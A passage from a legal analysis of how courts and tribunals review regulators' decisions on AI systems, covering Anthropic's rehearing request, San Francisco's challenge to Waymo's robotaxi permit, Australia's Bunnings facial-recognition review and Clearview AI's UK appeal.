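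The majority's treatment of opacity could matter most. A regulator might refuse a model that has passed every test, because no test can show how it will behave in an emergency. If a court accepts general unpredictability as a sufficient reason, the developer could not answer the regulator with any test result. A statute could avoid this by stating what evidence is enough.

### Rehearing and appeal

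On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree to rehear it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent and the breadth of the majority's reading give the other judges a reason to rehear this one.

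In California, Lin had granted a temporary injunction in March, and the government appealed in April. The two sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In October the National Law Review reported that Lin had made the injunction permanent and that nothing further had happened in the case. The FASCSA exclusion remained in force, so military contractors still could not use Claude in their Pentagon work.

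## San Francisco's challenge to California's robotaxi permits

Unlike Anthropic, which went to court because the Pentagon had restricted its models, San Francisco sued because a regulator had approved an AI system. The city thought the system, Waymo's driverless taxi, had not yet proved safe enough for its streets. The city lost, even though its officials had opposed the application from the start and so avoided the problem in *NRC v. Texas*, where opponents could not sue because they had never been admitted to the agency's hearing.

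### Two permits

A company needs two permits to charge for driverless rides in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the vehicles may drive themselves on public roads, and approves the places, road types, speeds, weather and hours for doing so. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates hired passenger transport as well as utilities, decides whether the company may carry paying passengers.

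The CPUC set out this division of work in a general ruling in 2020, known as the Deployment Decision. The CPUC left "vehicle safety" to the DMV and took responsibility for "passenger safety". An applicant must hold a DMV permit and file a passenger safety plan explaining, for example, how riders will find the right car, reach the company's staff and get help if someone threatens them. In the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which approved Waymo's permit, staff assessed whether the application was complete and the plan reasonable. They did not require a particular driving record, because the CPUC had decided in 2020 not to set performance targets until the industry was more mature.

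The DMV's test relied heavily on the manufacturer's own judgement. According to the CPUC's *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* (2024), one condition of a DMV permit was that the manufacturer had tested its vehicles and was "satisfied" from the results that they were safe for public roads.

### The August 2023 approvals

On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Both companies could already offer such rides for free (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023). Because the CPUC did not limit their fleet sizes, the city worried about what would happen once the companies could earn money from each extra car.

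San Francisco (2023) set out its evidence in a later application for rehearing. It had logged almost 600 incidents involving driverless cars between June 2022 and June 2023, including sudden stops and erratic driving. Firefighters had filed 55 written reports of cars getting in their way, for instance by blocking a fire station or coming too close to hoses. At a meeting three days before the vote, Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told commissioners that a fire can double in size in a minute. Waymo said at the meeting that when its staff had to retrieve a stranded car, it took them 10 minutes on average.

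The CPUC agreed that such incidents were hazardous, but called the city's reports "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change its conclusions. It also held that the city's protest lacked proper grounds, because a protest against this kind of application may not reopen an earlier decision or rest purely on policy objections. It treated the protest only as a "response" and told the city to raise its requests for better data in a separate rulemaking.

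The city's evidence was patchy partly because of the CPUC's rules. Companies did not have to report unplanned stops, and the public could see only redacted versions of their quarterly reports. City officials therefore relied on whoever happened to report an incident. They admitted in their first protest that most of the incidents they had documented involved cars from companies other than Waymo. Without mileage figures, they couldn't tell whether Waymo's cars had fewer documented incidents because they drove better or because they drove less.

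### The dispute over crash rates

The city also calculated that Waymo's cars appeared to have more injury collisions per mile than average human drivers. The CPUC objected that the city had extrapolated from only 1.9 million miles and apparently two collisions, and compared the result with a national average that included quiet rural roads.

The objection about sample size was sound. Two collisions in 1.9 million miles is about 105 per 100 million miles, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 380. The two cases were also poor evidence of bad driving. According to Waymo, another car hit its vehicle from behind in one case, and its vehicle touched nobody in the other. A safety driver was on board both times.

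But the CPUC's finding that Waymo had a "good safety record" also rested on limited data. The commission noted that Waymo's cars had caused no reported injuries in California when operating without a safety driver. A sample too small to show that the cars are worse than human drivers is usually also too small to show that they are as good. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma, who wanted to delay the vote, called the finding "short-sighted". The three commissioners in the majority said they voted yes because the companies had met the existing rules. Those rules did not require Waymo to prove that its cars drove better than people, so doubt about this did not count against it.

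### The Cruise collision

On the evening of October 2, 2023, an unidentified vehicle hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over the pedestrian before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, moving about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph. This account comes from the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

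Cruise met DMV officials and the highway patrol the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full footage on October 13. Cruise disputed this account, and Government Technology quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had shown officials the complete video "multiple times" at the meeting.

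On October 24, less than 11 weeks after the CPUC's vote, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, with immediate effect. It found that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) adds that the suspension had no set length and that Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Under the Deployment Decision, losing the DMV permit automatically suspended the CPUC's permission.

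The collision shows how much both regulators relied on the companies for facts, although the city had mainly complained about other kinds of problems and a vehicle outside Cruise's control had started the crash. The CPUC left the vehicles' safety to the DMV, which said it would have had an incomplete picture of the crash if another agency had not told it more. Similarly, when the CPUC rejected the city's analysis of Waymo's crashes, it relied on Waymo's descriptions of them.

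### The request for rehearing

On August 16 the city asked the CPUC to suspend the approvals. On September 11 it applied for a rehearing of the Waymo approval, and it filed a similar application about Cruise. The city made three main arguments.

The city's first argument was that the CPUC had used the wrong procedure. Waymo had applied by "advice letter", which the CPUC's rules describe as a "quick and simplified" process for requests unlikely to be controversial or to raise important policy questions. This process does not include an evidentiary hearing. The city complained that even the fire chief's evidence of August 7 had not formally become part of the review.

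Second, the city argued that the CPUC had neglected its duty to the public. The statute on hired passenger transport lists promoting "carrier and public safety" among its purposes, and the city thought the CPUC could not leave the safety of pedestrians and firefighters to the DMV. Third, the city argued that the CPUC should have studied the environmental effects of large driverless fleets.

The CPUC changed its reasoning on the environmental point, then refused the rehearing on November 8. A year later, it refused a similar request from Los Angeles, explaining that a rehearing is for correcting legal errors, not for reweighing the evidence.

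### The Court of Appeal's ruling

San Francisco petitioned the California Court of Appeal on December 11, 2023. Under a statute, its environmental claims went to the California Supreme Court, where they were still pending in October 2024. The Court of Appeal could have rejected the other claims without a full written decision (Downey Brand, 2021), but it heard the city's lawyers in November 2024. They argued that "there are no guardrails" on Waymo's operations (Atkins, 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*).

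Three justices ruled for the CPUC on January 14, 2025. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* explains that the agency's findings carry a "strong presumption" of correctness because California's constitution created it. The court would reverse the CPUC only if "no reasonable person could reach the conclusions it did".

The justices thought the CPUC could reasonably focus on passengers, because the DMV knew far more about the safety of driverless vehicles. They accepted the advice-letter procedure because the Deployment Decision had authorised it. They also found that the small number of minor incidents involving driverless Waymo cars was enough evidence of a good safety record. Isolated traffic violations did not matter, because the CPUC refuses or revokes a permit only for "repeated or egregious" ones. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety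 Nod* (2025) reports that the court also rejected the city's crash rate as an "extrapolated number".

The court therefore resolved the city's legal claims without deciding for itself whether Waymo's cars were safe enough. The DMV was the regulator responsible for that question, but the city had petitioned against the CPUC's permit.

The justices also relied on the absence of any court challenge to the Deployment Decision. But in 2020, a challenger would have had little evidence of how driverless taxis behave on city streets. By the time San Francisco had that evidence, the CPUC regarded the policy as settled. Objectors to nuclear reactors face a similar obstacle when they cannot use a licensing hearing to challenge a general rule. A regulator could reduce this obstacle by promising to reopen a rule if incidents exceed a stated level.

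### A later limit on deference

Seven months after the Waymo ruling, the California Supreme Court limited how much courts defer to the CPUC. In *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Com* (2025), a case about rooftop solar power, it held that the Court of Appeal had been too deferential and should have used its own judgement about what the statute meant. *Loper Bright* had made a similar change in the federal courts a year earlier.

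The solar ruling would help San Francisco most with its public safety argument. The CPUC told Los Angeles that the words "carrier and public safety" appear in the statute's preamble, and that later provisions specify what the commission must do, such as handling consumer complaints promptly. A court would now have to decide independently whether that reading is right. It could still defer to the CPUC's finding that Waymo had a good safety record, so the city might lose even if the court agreed with its reading of the statute.

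### What companies and outsiders can demand

A suspended company can get a hearing much faster than a city that objects to an approval. When the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, it gave the company a written order stating the facts and regulations behind the decision. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV then had to hold within 21 days. Cruise could also apply to have its permits restored once it had corrected the problems.

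San Francisco could file a written protest and comment on the draft approval, and the CPUC answered the city's main points in writing. But the city had no right to question Waymo's witnesses, and it waited 17 months after the approval for a court ruling. Anyone may file a protest, so an ordinary resident had the same formal rights but lacked the fire department's records and the city's lawyers.

Neither the request for a hearing nor the city's court petition automatically put the regulator's decision on hold. That protects the public during a challenge to a suspension, but leaves the public bearing the risk during a challenge to an approval. Waymo kept operating and expanding during the city's case.

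The court's standard of review does not itself favour companies. If the CPUC had refused Waymo a permit, Waymo would probably have faced the same strong presumption that the CPUC was right. Waymo had the advantage in evidence because it knew how far its cars had driven and what their cameras had recorded. Better public reporting might therefore have helped San Francisco more than stricter review by the court.

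Outsiders found it even harder to challenge later expansions. CPUC staff can approve an expansion without a vote because, according to the CPUC (2024), they "need only determine as a technical matter" whether earlier decisions already allow it. When Waymo applied in January 2024 to serve parts of Los Angeles and San Mateo counties, five parties protested. Staff found that none had proper grounds and approved the application in six weeks. Nobody protested the next expansion, which the CPUC (2025) approved in May 2025.

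### The rules in 2026

On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted new rules that address several of San Francisco's complaints. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must report how far their vehicles drive and when they become immobilised. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official message. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, so it can respond to a problem without suspending the whole service.

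To obtain a permit, a manufacturer must now submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that its vehicles and operations are safe. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says the DMV will assess the substance of each safety case and may bring in outside experts. Before allowing commercial service, the DMV must give public notice and be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death, a phrase the rules do not define. A court could check whether the DMV had dealt with the evidence in a safety case, but would have no numerical threshold to apply.

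The rules require an ordinary-sized vehicle to cover at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can enter commercial service. This 100,000-mile minimum is about a nineteenth of the mileage that the CPUC considered too small to support the city's estimate of injury collisions. Testing over that distance may reveal common faults, but the DMV will need other evidence to judge the risk of rare crashes.

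The DMV's changes did not alter the CPUC's separate requirements. In August 2026 the CPUC (2026) approved another Waymo expansion and a new vehicle, the Ojai, still under the Deployment Decision. Outsiders have also tried legislation, but state legislators shelved a bill in 2024 that would have given cities more control. In March 2026 several branches of a public service union filed a formal complaint against Waymo with the CPUC (SEIU, *Appendix to Complaint*, 2026).

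The CPUC has also opened a rulemaking on driverless passenger services and held a first conference on it in January 2026. The commission asked how stalled robotaxis had affected police and fire crews during the power cuts that began on December 20, 2025. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA (2026), filed comments in February. In this proceeding, the city can ask the CPUC to change the policy itself, which it could not do by protesting Waymo's permit.

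## Australia: a tribunal retakes the decision on Bunnings' facial recognition

The California court did not have to decide whether Waymo's cars were safe enough. Australian courts also leave such questions to regulators, but Parliament can let a tribunal decide them afresh. In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal did this with the privacy regulator's ruling against facial recognition at Bunnings, Australia's largest hardware chain, and reversed the ruling's most important finding.

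### The Administrative Review Tribunal

The Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. Under the Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026), it may use every power and discretion that the original decision-maker had. Lawyers say it stands in the regulator's shoes as it looks for the "correct or preferable" decision.

The regulator is a party to the case, but it must use its best endeavours to help the Tribunal reach the right decision, even if that differs from its own. The Tribunal can also limit the facts, evidence and issues it considers, which might keep a dispute over thousands of test results manageable.

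The Tribunal can review a decision only if a statute or regulation says so. If a new AI law did not provide for Tribunal review, a developer would have to challenge a decision in court. Parliament has allowed the Tribunal to review some security decisions, such as the Treasurer's finding that a foreign investment poses a national security risk, for which the Act has special procedures.

Anyone may apply if a reviewable decision affects their interests. The Act treats an organisation as affected if the decision relates to a stated purpose that the organisation already had when the regulator made the decision. A digital rights group could therefore challenge the approval of an AI system without showing that the system had injured the group, which an American federal court would normally require.

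### The 2024 determination

Bunnings used facial recognition in more than 60 stores in Victoria and New South Wales between November 2018 and November 2021. Cameras captured the face of everyone who came in, and software converted each image into a vector set, a string of numbers that describes a face. It then compared the numbers with those of people Bunnings considered a risk because of actual or suspected violence, threats, fraud or serious theft. Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology* puts this watchlist at a few hundred people. A match alerted a small group of staff. If there was no match, the system deleted the data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds, according to KWM's *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*.

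The Privacy Act 1988 normally requires a company to get consent before collecting sensitive information, including biometric data. Bunnings relied on two exceptions. One applies if a company has reason to suspect unlawful activity related to its business and reasonably believes that collecting the information is necessary to take appropriate action. The other applies if getting consent is unreasonable or impracticable and the company reasonably believes that the collection is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to life, health or safety.

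In October 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, decided that neither exception applied. Her office, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), explained her reasons in the announcement *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*. Facial recognition may have been efficient and cheap, but she considered it the most intrusive option available because it interfered with the privacy of everyone who entered, not just high-risk individuals. She also found that Bunnings had not told customers about the system, described it in its privacy policy, or set up proper procedures for complying with the Act.

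Bunnings had already paused the system during her investigation. Her orders, listed in OAIC's *Bunnings determination*, required the company not to resume the unlawful practices, to publish a statement about them, and to destroy any data it still held after a year.

### The evidence before the Tribunal

Bunnings asked for a review on November 25, 2024, and the case went to a Tribunal panel that handles issues of wider importance. At the hearing in October 2025, Bunnings employees described thefts, threats and assaults in the stores. *FRT was logical choice for gang-targeted retailer, Bunnings witness tells Australian court* (Panichi, 2025) reports a security expert's testimony about organised gangs that stole valuable tools. Bunnings' head of investigations and security testified about why the company believed no other measure could stop repeat offenders before they acted.

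The Tribunal accepted that Bunnings had a "very serious problem" with repeat offenders, as Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* reports. It thought Bunnings' position differed from that of most retailers because its stores are very large, have several entrances (some drive-through), and keep goods such as axes and drills on the shelves.

Bunnings also had evidence that the system worked. Thefts had fallen, and the software had produced many matches and alerts. The number of alerts is weak evidence by itself, since a system that often mistook innocent shoppers for offenders would also produce many. But staff checked matches for mistakes, and the fall in theft is stronger evidence.

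Expert evidence about the technology helped the Commissioner. Bunnings argued that it had not collected data about unmatched customers, because the data stayed in a server's memory for only a few thousandths of a second. The Tribunal found that the cameras and servers worked together as one system, and that the Act sets no minimum time for a "collection". It also followed an earlier Australian decision about the facial recognition company Clearview AI in treating face images gathered for identification as biometric information. Bunnings therefore needed an exception for every customer it scanned.

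### The finding that changed

On February 4, 2026, the Tribunal held that both exceptions applied. It therefore reversed the Commissioner's finding that Bunnings had unlawfully collected sensitive information without consent, but the other three findings stood.

Lawyers disagree about why the result changed. LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful?* attributes it to different findings of fact, because the Tribunal kept the Commissioner's framework. Both decision-makers asked whether the technology suited the problem, whether less intrusive alternatives existed, and whether the benefits justified the loss of privacy. Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* puts more weight on what the law means by a reasonable belief. It argues that the Commissioner came close to demanding proof, and that she concentrated on the system's gaps, such as offenders in balaclavas, rather than on evidence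 from Bunnings that it had stopped repeat offenders. If that is right, much of the important evidence was already available in 2024, and the Tribunal mainly judged it differently.

The parties also disagreed about the legal test, with the Commissioner arguing that "necessary" meant essential. Bunnings quoted the official guidelines on the Act, which the Commissioner's own office publishes. Under these guidelines, something can be necessary without being indispensable, as long as it is more than helpful or convenient. The Tribunal preferred this definition.

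The other dispute was over which crimes the system should be judged against. The Commissioner wanted to count all crime in the stores, which would make the system look ineffective because it could not recognise first-time offenders. The Tribunal accepted that Bunnings was trying to deal only with known repeat offenders, against whom the system had a much better chance of working. A regulator testing an AI safeguard faces a similar choice, since a filter may stop most amateurs but hardly any experts.

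The Tribunal also weighed the crime against the intrusion on privacy differently from the Commissioner. According to Holding Redlich's *Learnings from the Bunnings FRT appeal* (2026), the Tribunal considered the crime more serious, and the intrusion less severe because of the rapid deletion and the protection against cyberattacks. It still described scanning every customer as a significant intrusion.

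The wording of the exceptions probably mattered most. They depend on whether the company "reasonably believes" that collecting the information is necessary, not on whether it actually is. According to KWM, the Tribunal said it did not have to decide which of the competing views was more persuasive, only whether Bunnings' view was reasonably open to it. So although the Tribunal could replace the Commissioner's judgement with its own, it had to leave some room for the company's. Even merits review may not produce an independent verdict on a technology if the statutory test is only whether its user had a reasonable view of it.

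### The findings that stood

Bunnings' early signs mentioned only video surveillance. Later signs said this "may include facial recognition", although the system was scanning everybody. The Tribunal agreed with the Commissioner that neither version told customers what was happening, why, or what would follow if Bunnings did not collect their data. Bunnings argued that describing the system in its privacy policy would warn offenders, but the Tribunal replied that a warning might deter them.

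Bunnings had taken legal advice, trained staff and restricted access to the data, but National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings* (2026) reports that the Tribunal faulted it for not conducting a formal, structured and documented assessment of the privacy risks. The company could therefore show in 2025 that its choice had been reasonable, but not that it had properly examined those risks in 2018. The Act treats these as separate duties, so the Tribunal could find for Bunnings on the first alone.

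### No appeal, and a wider rollout

The Commissioner could have appealed to the Federal Court only on a question of law, such as whether the Tribunal had misread "necessary" or set too low a standard for a reasonable belief. The court would not have weighed shoplifting against privacy again. She announced in OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* that she had not appealed, and she advised retailers to treat the decision as a case study and not as a "green light". Digital Policy Alert's *Privacy Commissioner issued statement on administrative tribunal's decision on Bunnings's use* dates her statement to March 5.

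The review took more than 14 months from application to decision. The delay did Bunnings little harm because it had stopped using the system in 2021, but a frontier AI model might be obsolete before such a case ended. The original decision stays in force during a review unless the Tribunal suspends it.

The Tribunal made its ruling a "guidance decision". Members who are not judges must consider it in similar cases, although failing to do so does not invalidate their decisions. The ruling may soon affect the retailer Kmart, which is challenging the Commissioner's August 2025 ruling against its use of facial recognition. OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* says the Tribunal will hear the challenge in early 2027.

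Bunnings announced in early December 2026 that it would introduce facial recognition in South Australia in February 2027 and in other states later that year. It says it is completing a privacy impact assessment and improving its signs and policy. Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia* (2026) reports that the new system will delete unmatched data within two seconds. That limit is almost 500 times the average deletion time in the earlier trial. Fast deletion was one of the Tribunal's reasons for accepting the intrusion, and the Tribunal examined only the old system, though the difference may be harmless. The Commissioner's office says it did not approve the new plans.

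Privacy groups object to the rollout. John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia told Information Age that it treats every customer as a suspect, and Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* warns that the decision could lead to uncontrolled use of the technology. The Tribunal relied on Bunnings' particular crime problem, so an ordinary clothes shop should find it harder to rely on the decision. However, each retailer first judges its own circumstances, and that judgement may go unchecked until the Commissioner investigates.

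### Why a court could not have done the same

If Bunnings' only option had been to go to court, a judge could have ruled that the Commissioner had misread "necessary" and sent the case back to her, but could not have made the decision for her. She might then have reached the same result by giving more weight to privacy.

This limit comes partly from the Australian Constitution, which separates the federal courts from the rest of government. In the Boilermakers' case of 1956, the High Court held that Parliament may not give a federal court non-judicial work. Choosing the preferable policy outcome is administrative work. The Tribunal's president and some of its deputy presidents are judges, but they serve as individuals, not as a court. State parliaments have more freedom, and New South Wales lets its Land and Environment Court rehear many planning decisions on the merits.

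In *Attorney-General (NSW) v Quin* (1990), Justice Gerard Brennan explained that courts declare and enforce the legal limits of a power, while whoever holds the power decides the merits within those limits. The same division applies when a court reviews the Tribunal. In one case, a state body cancelled a teacher's registration and the Tribunal's predecessor set the cancellation aside. The Federal Court allowed the state body's appeal but returned the case to a tribunal with different members to decide according to law (McEvoy, 2024).

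### Craig and the errors that count

Courts need a way to distinguish errors that take an official outside the law from poor decisions within it. *Craig v South Australia* (1995) began when a trial judge halted a prosecution because the defendant could not afford a lawyer. The state asked a higher court to quash that order. The High Court held that any mistake of law by the judge was within his jurisdiction, because courts generally have authority to decide legal questions, even if they decide them wrongly.

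The High Court contrasted this with administrative tribunals, which normally have no authority to settle questions of law. A tribunal exceeds its powers if a legal error leads it to ask the wrong question, ignore relevant material or rely on irrelevant material, and the error affects its decision. Courts have since applied the same approach to ministers and officials. An AI regulator that banned a model after testing for the wrong kind of harm could make a jurisdictional error even if its measurements were accurate.

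This is a much wider ground of challenge than an ultra vires claim in the United States, because an ordinary misreading of a statute is often enough if it leads the regulator to ask the wrong question. An Australian company in Legion's position could have argued that using a model over the internet is not an export, and would not have needed to show that the government had broken a specific prohibition.

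### Why Parliament cannot remove this review

Governments have often tried to make decisions final by passing privative clauses, which are meant to stop courts from reviewing them. The clause in Australia's Migration Act was written to prevent any court from challenging, quashing or calling into question most migration decisions. In *Plaintiff S157/2002 v Commonwealth* (2003), an asylum seeker argued that a tribunal had used damaging material against him without letting him respond.

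The High Court left the clause in force, but reasoned that it protected only decisions made under the Act, and that a decision affected by jurisdictional error was not made under the Act. The court read the clause this way because of section 75(v) of the Constitution, which lets people ask the High Court for orders against federal officers who act unlawfully. Parliament cannot repeal that section by ordinary legislation, because changing the Constitution requires a referendum.

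*Kirk v Industrial Court of New South Wales* (2010) extended the protection to decisions under state law. The manager of a farm owned by Graeme Kirk's company died when his all-terrain vehicle overturned. A specialist court convicted Kirk and the company of safety offences, although the charges did not identify what they should have done to prevent the accident. The court also let the prosecution call Kirk as a witness against himself. A state privative clause barred review of the specialist court's decisions.

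The High Court quashed the convictions. It held that a state parliament cannot take away its supreme court's power to correct jurisdictional errors, because the Constitution assumes that each state has a supreme court and this power is one of such a court's defining features. A state that licensed robotaxis could therefore deny objectors a merits appeal, but it could not stop its supreme court from correcting the regulator's jurisdictional errors.

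Parliament also cannot defeat judicial review by keeping evidence from the judge. In *Graham v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the minister had cancelled a visa using secret information from law enforcement agencies, and under a statute he could not be required to show it to a court. The High Court held the restriction invalid to the extent that it stopped federal judges from obtaining material they needed to decide whether he had acted lawfully. Courts can still protect genuine secrets, but they decide whether secrecy should prevail. If Australia banned an AI model because of classified test results, Parliament could not simply forbid the judge to see them.

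Australia's Parliament could exempt export controls from review by the Tribunal and under the *Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977*, much as Congress exempted them from most of the APA, but the review protected by section 75(v) would remain. Parliament can still make that review less effective by giving the regulator a very broad power, which leaves judges few conditions to enforce.

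### When an error makes no difference

A challenger must usually show that the error was material. In *Hossain v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2018), a tribunal had refused a man a partner visa both because he applied too late and because he owed money to the government. The tribunal misread the rule about late applications, but its finding on the debt was lawful and required it to refuse the visa anyway. The High Court therefore held that the mistake was not a jurisdictional error.

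Suppose a regulator must refuse any AI model that fails either a cybersecurity threshold or a biological weapons threshold, and finds that a model fails both. If the regulator misread the cybersecurity threshold but made a lawful finding on the biological one, the developer's legal challenge would fail, because that finding alone requires refusal. The developer could win if the regulator had instead weighed the two risks together, because a correct reading of one might have changed the decision, as in *LPDT*.

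### The waste plant in Enfield

*Corporation of the City of Enfield v Development Assessment Commission* (2000) shows how far a court may go into a technical question. The company Collex wanted to extend its liquid-waste treatment plant in a suburb of Adelaide. Planning law distinguished "general industry" from "special industry", which covered activities likely to create fumes, smells or foul discharges that would harm people or offend the neighbours. If the plant was special industry, the planning commission could approve it only with the agreement of the minister and the local council.

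The commission classified the plant as general industry and approved it, and the council sued. The trial judge heard evidence about the plant, including expert evidence, and decided that it was special industry. On appeal, the state's Full Court thought he should have deferred more to the commission's view. The High Court disagreed, because the commission's power to approve the plant depended on the classification, so a court had to decide for itself whether it was right.

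The judges declined to adopt *Chevron* deference, which American courts still applied at the time, but they allowed a court to give weight to a specialist body's opinion. The weight depends on factors such as the body's field, its members' qualifications, the material it had, and whether it disclosed its reasoning. A regulator whose testers published their methods would be in a stronger position than one that produced only a score.

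In *Enfield*, the definition of special industry required the court to decide how much gas came out of a pipe, predict the effect on neighbours and judge what they would find offensive. A question can therefore be a jurisdictional fact even if it is technical or uncertain. This approach differs sharply from *Baltimore Gas*, where the court deferred to an agency's predictions.

### How the wording of a statute decides the depth of review

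Under the planning law in Enfield, the commission's power depended on what the plant actually was. If it had depended on the commission's opinion of the plant, the trial judge would have had much less to decide. The table applies this distinction to four possible wordings in an AI statute.

| Wording of the condition for approval | What an Australian court would probably ask |
|---|---|
| "if the model meets the threshold" | Did the model in fact meet it, on the evidence now before the court? |
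| "if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the model meets the threshold" | Did the known facts justify that belief? |
| "if the regulator is satisfied that the model meets the threshold" | Did the regulator understand the threshold, and reach its view honestly and rationally? |
| "if the developer reasonably believes that the model meets the threshold" | Did the regulator apply the right test to the developer's belief? |

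The first wording might create a jurisdictional fact, but it doesn't guarantee one. Judges also consider whether Parliament meant every mistake about the fact to invalidate the decision, and how much trouble invalidating it would cause. So an error about a building's height may leave its planning consent valid. A challenger would have the best chance if the statute set a clear numerical limit and banned the approval of any model that exceeds it.

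The second wording comes from laws on search warrants. In *George v Rockett* (1990), the High Court held that when a statute requires reasonable grounds for a belief, there must be facts that would lead a reasonable person to hold it. An official who sincerely holds the belief without such facts has no power to act. Under this wording, a judge would examine the regulator's test results but would not have to decide whether the model was safe.

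The third wording protects the regulator most, but its decisions can still be reviewed. If its officials tested a version of the model that the developer never planned to release, they could not lawfully be satisfied that the planned version met the threshold. In *Buck v Bavone* (1976), a case about a potato marketing board, Justice Harry Gibbs explained that it is hard to show a legal error when the official must be satisfied about a matter of opinion, policy or taste. "Satisfied that the model refuses 99% of the listed requests" would therefore be easier to review than "satisfied that the model is acceptably safe", even though both leave the decision with the regulator.

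The fourth wording resembles the Privacy Act's exceptions and the old Californian rule that a robotaxi maker had to be "satisfied" that its vehicles were safe. The developer makes the first judgement, so a regulator, and even a tribunal reviewing the merits, may have to accept a view it does not share.

Letting courts find the fact has serious drawbacks. If a judge found two years after a regulator approved a model that it had never met the threshold, the approval might have been invalid from the start, even if the regulator had acted in good faith and millions of people had relied on the approval. The judge would also have to choose between rival experts on how to test the model, without the staff or equipment to run the tests. A parliament that wanted a second opinion on the measurement without making approvals this uncertain could write "if the regulator is satisfied" and also give the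 Tribunal power to review the decision. The Tribunal could then repeat the measurement and substitute its own result, while the courts checked only that the regulator and the Tribunal had stayed within the law.

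## Britain: Clearview AI's appeal and the narrowing of appeals on the merits

Britain also lets a tribunal make some regulators' decisions afresh on appeal, including those of its privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner. In 2022 the facial recognition company Clearview AI appealed to such a tribunal against a £7.5 million fine and an order to delete British residents' data. More than four years later, no tribunal has decided whether Clearview broke the law, because the two sides still dispute whether the Commissioner had any power over the company. Meanwhile, Parliament has replaced this kind of appeal, known as a merits appeal, with judicial review in other fields.

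### Clearview's service

Clearview is an American company that copies photographs of people from public websites. The First-tier Tribunal's *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023) puts the company's database at more than 20 billion images in October 2022, growing by about 75 million a day. As at Bunnings, software turns faces into numbers to compare them. When a client uploads a picture, the software returns up to 120 similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. The client decides whether the faces belong to the person in the picture, and may also learn that person's job, friends or whereabouts.

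The Commissioner accused Clearview of breaking many data protection rules, including those on having a lawful basis for collecting data, telling people about it and assessing the risks to them. Clearview denied every breach. It also argued that the Commissioner had no authority over a foreign company that worked only for foreign governments.

### The 2023 ruling on jurisdiction

Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the First-tier Tribunal could review any finding of fact behind the Commissioner's notices. If it thought the Commissioner should have used his discretion differently, it had to allow the appeal or substitute another decision. But it dealt with jurisdiction as a preliminary issue and left the alleged breaches for a later hearing.

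The tribunal still had to learn how the service worked, because this determined whether the law applied. The UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's data protection law, covers a foreign company if its use of personal data is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The tribunal reasoned that a description of behaviour includes a verb, so it covers what a person is doing but not their height or name. Police who used search results to find out what people were doing were therefore monitoring them. Clearview was not, because sorting faces by numerical similarity doesn't reveal what anyone is doing. However, the police could not have monitored people this way without Clearview's database, so the tribunal held that the company's work was related to their monitoring.

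The Commissioner won that argument but lost on an exclusion for activities outside the scope of EU law. Both sides accepted that the exclusion covered the acts of foreign governments. Clearview's general counsel testified that all its clients were law enforcement or national security bodies, or contractors doing such work, and the Commissioner offered no contrary evidence. The tribunal concluded that the exclusion also covered Clearview's work for these clients and allowed the appeal on October 17, 2023.

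The general counsel was the only witness, and he said he had no qualifications in computing. He was well placed to say who the clients were, but a ruling on the technology would have needed better evidence. The tribunal recorded that Clearview had scored above 99% for accuracy in a US government test, but it did not have to ask how often the system misled police in practice.

### The reversal and the second appeal

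The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) reversed this ruling on October 6. The three judges held that the exclusion covers only activities over which EU member states had kept control, and that a private company does not escape the law by selling services to foreign police. They also read "monitoring" more broadly than the First-tier Tribunal had. Automatically collecting and sorting data can count as monitoring if someone might later use it to profile a person, even if no human is watching.

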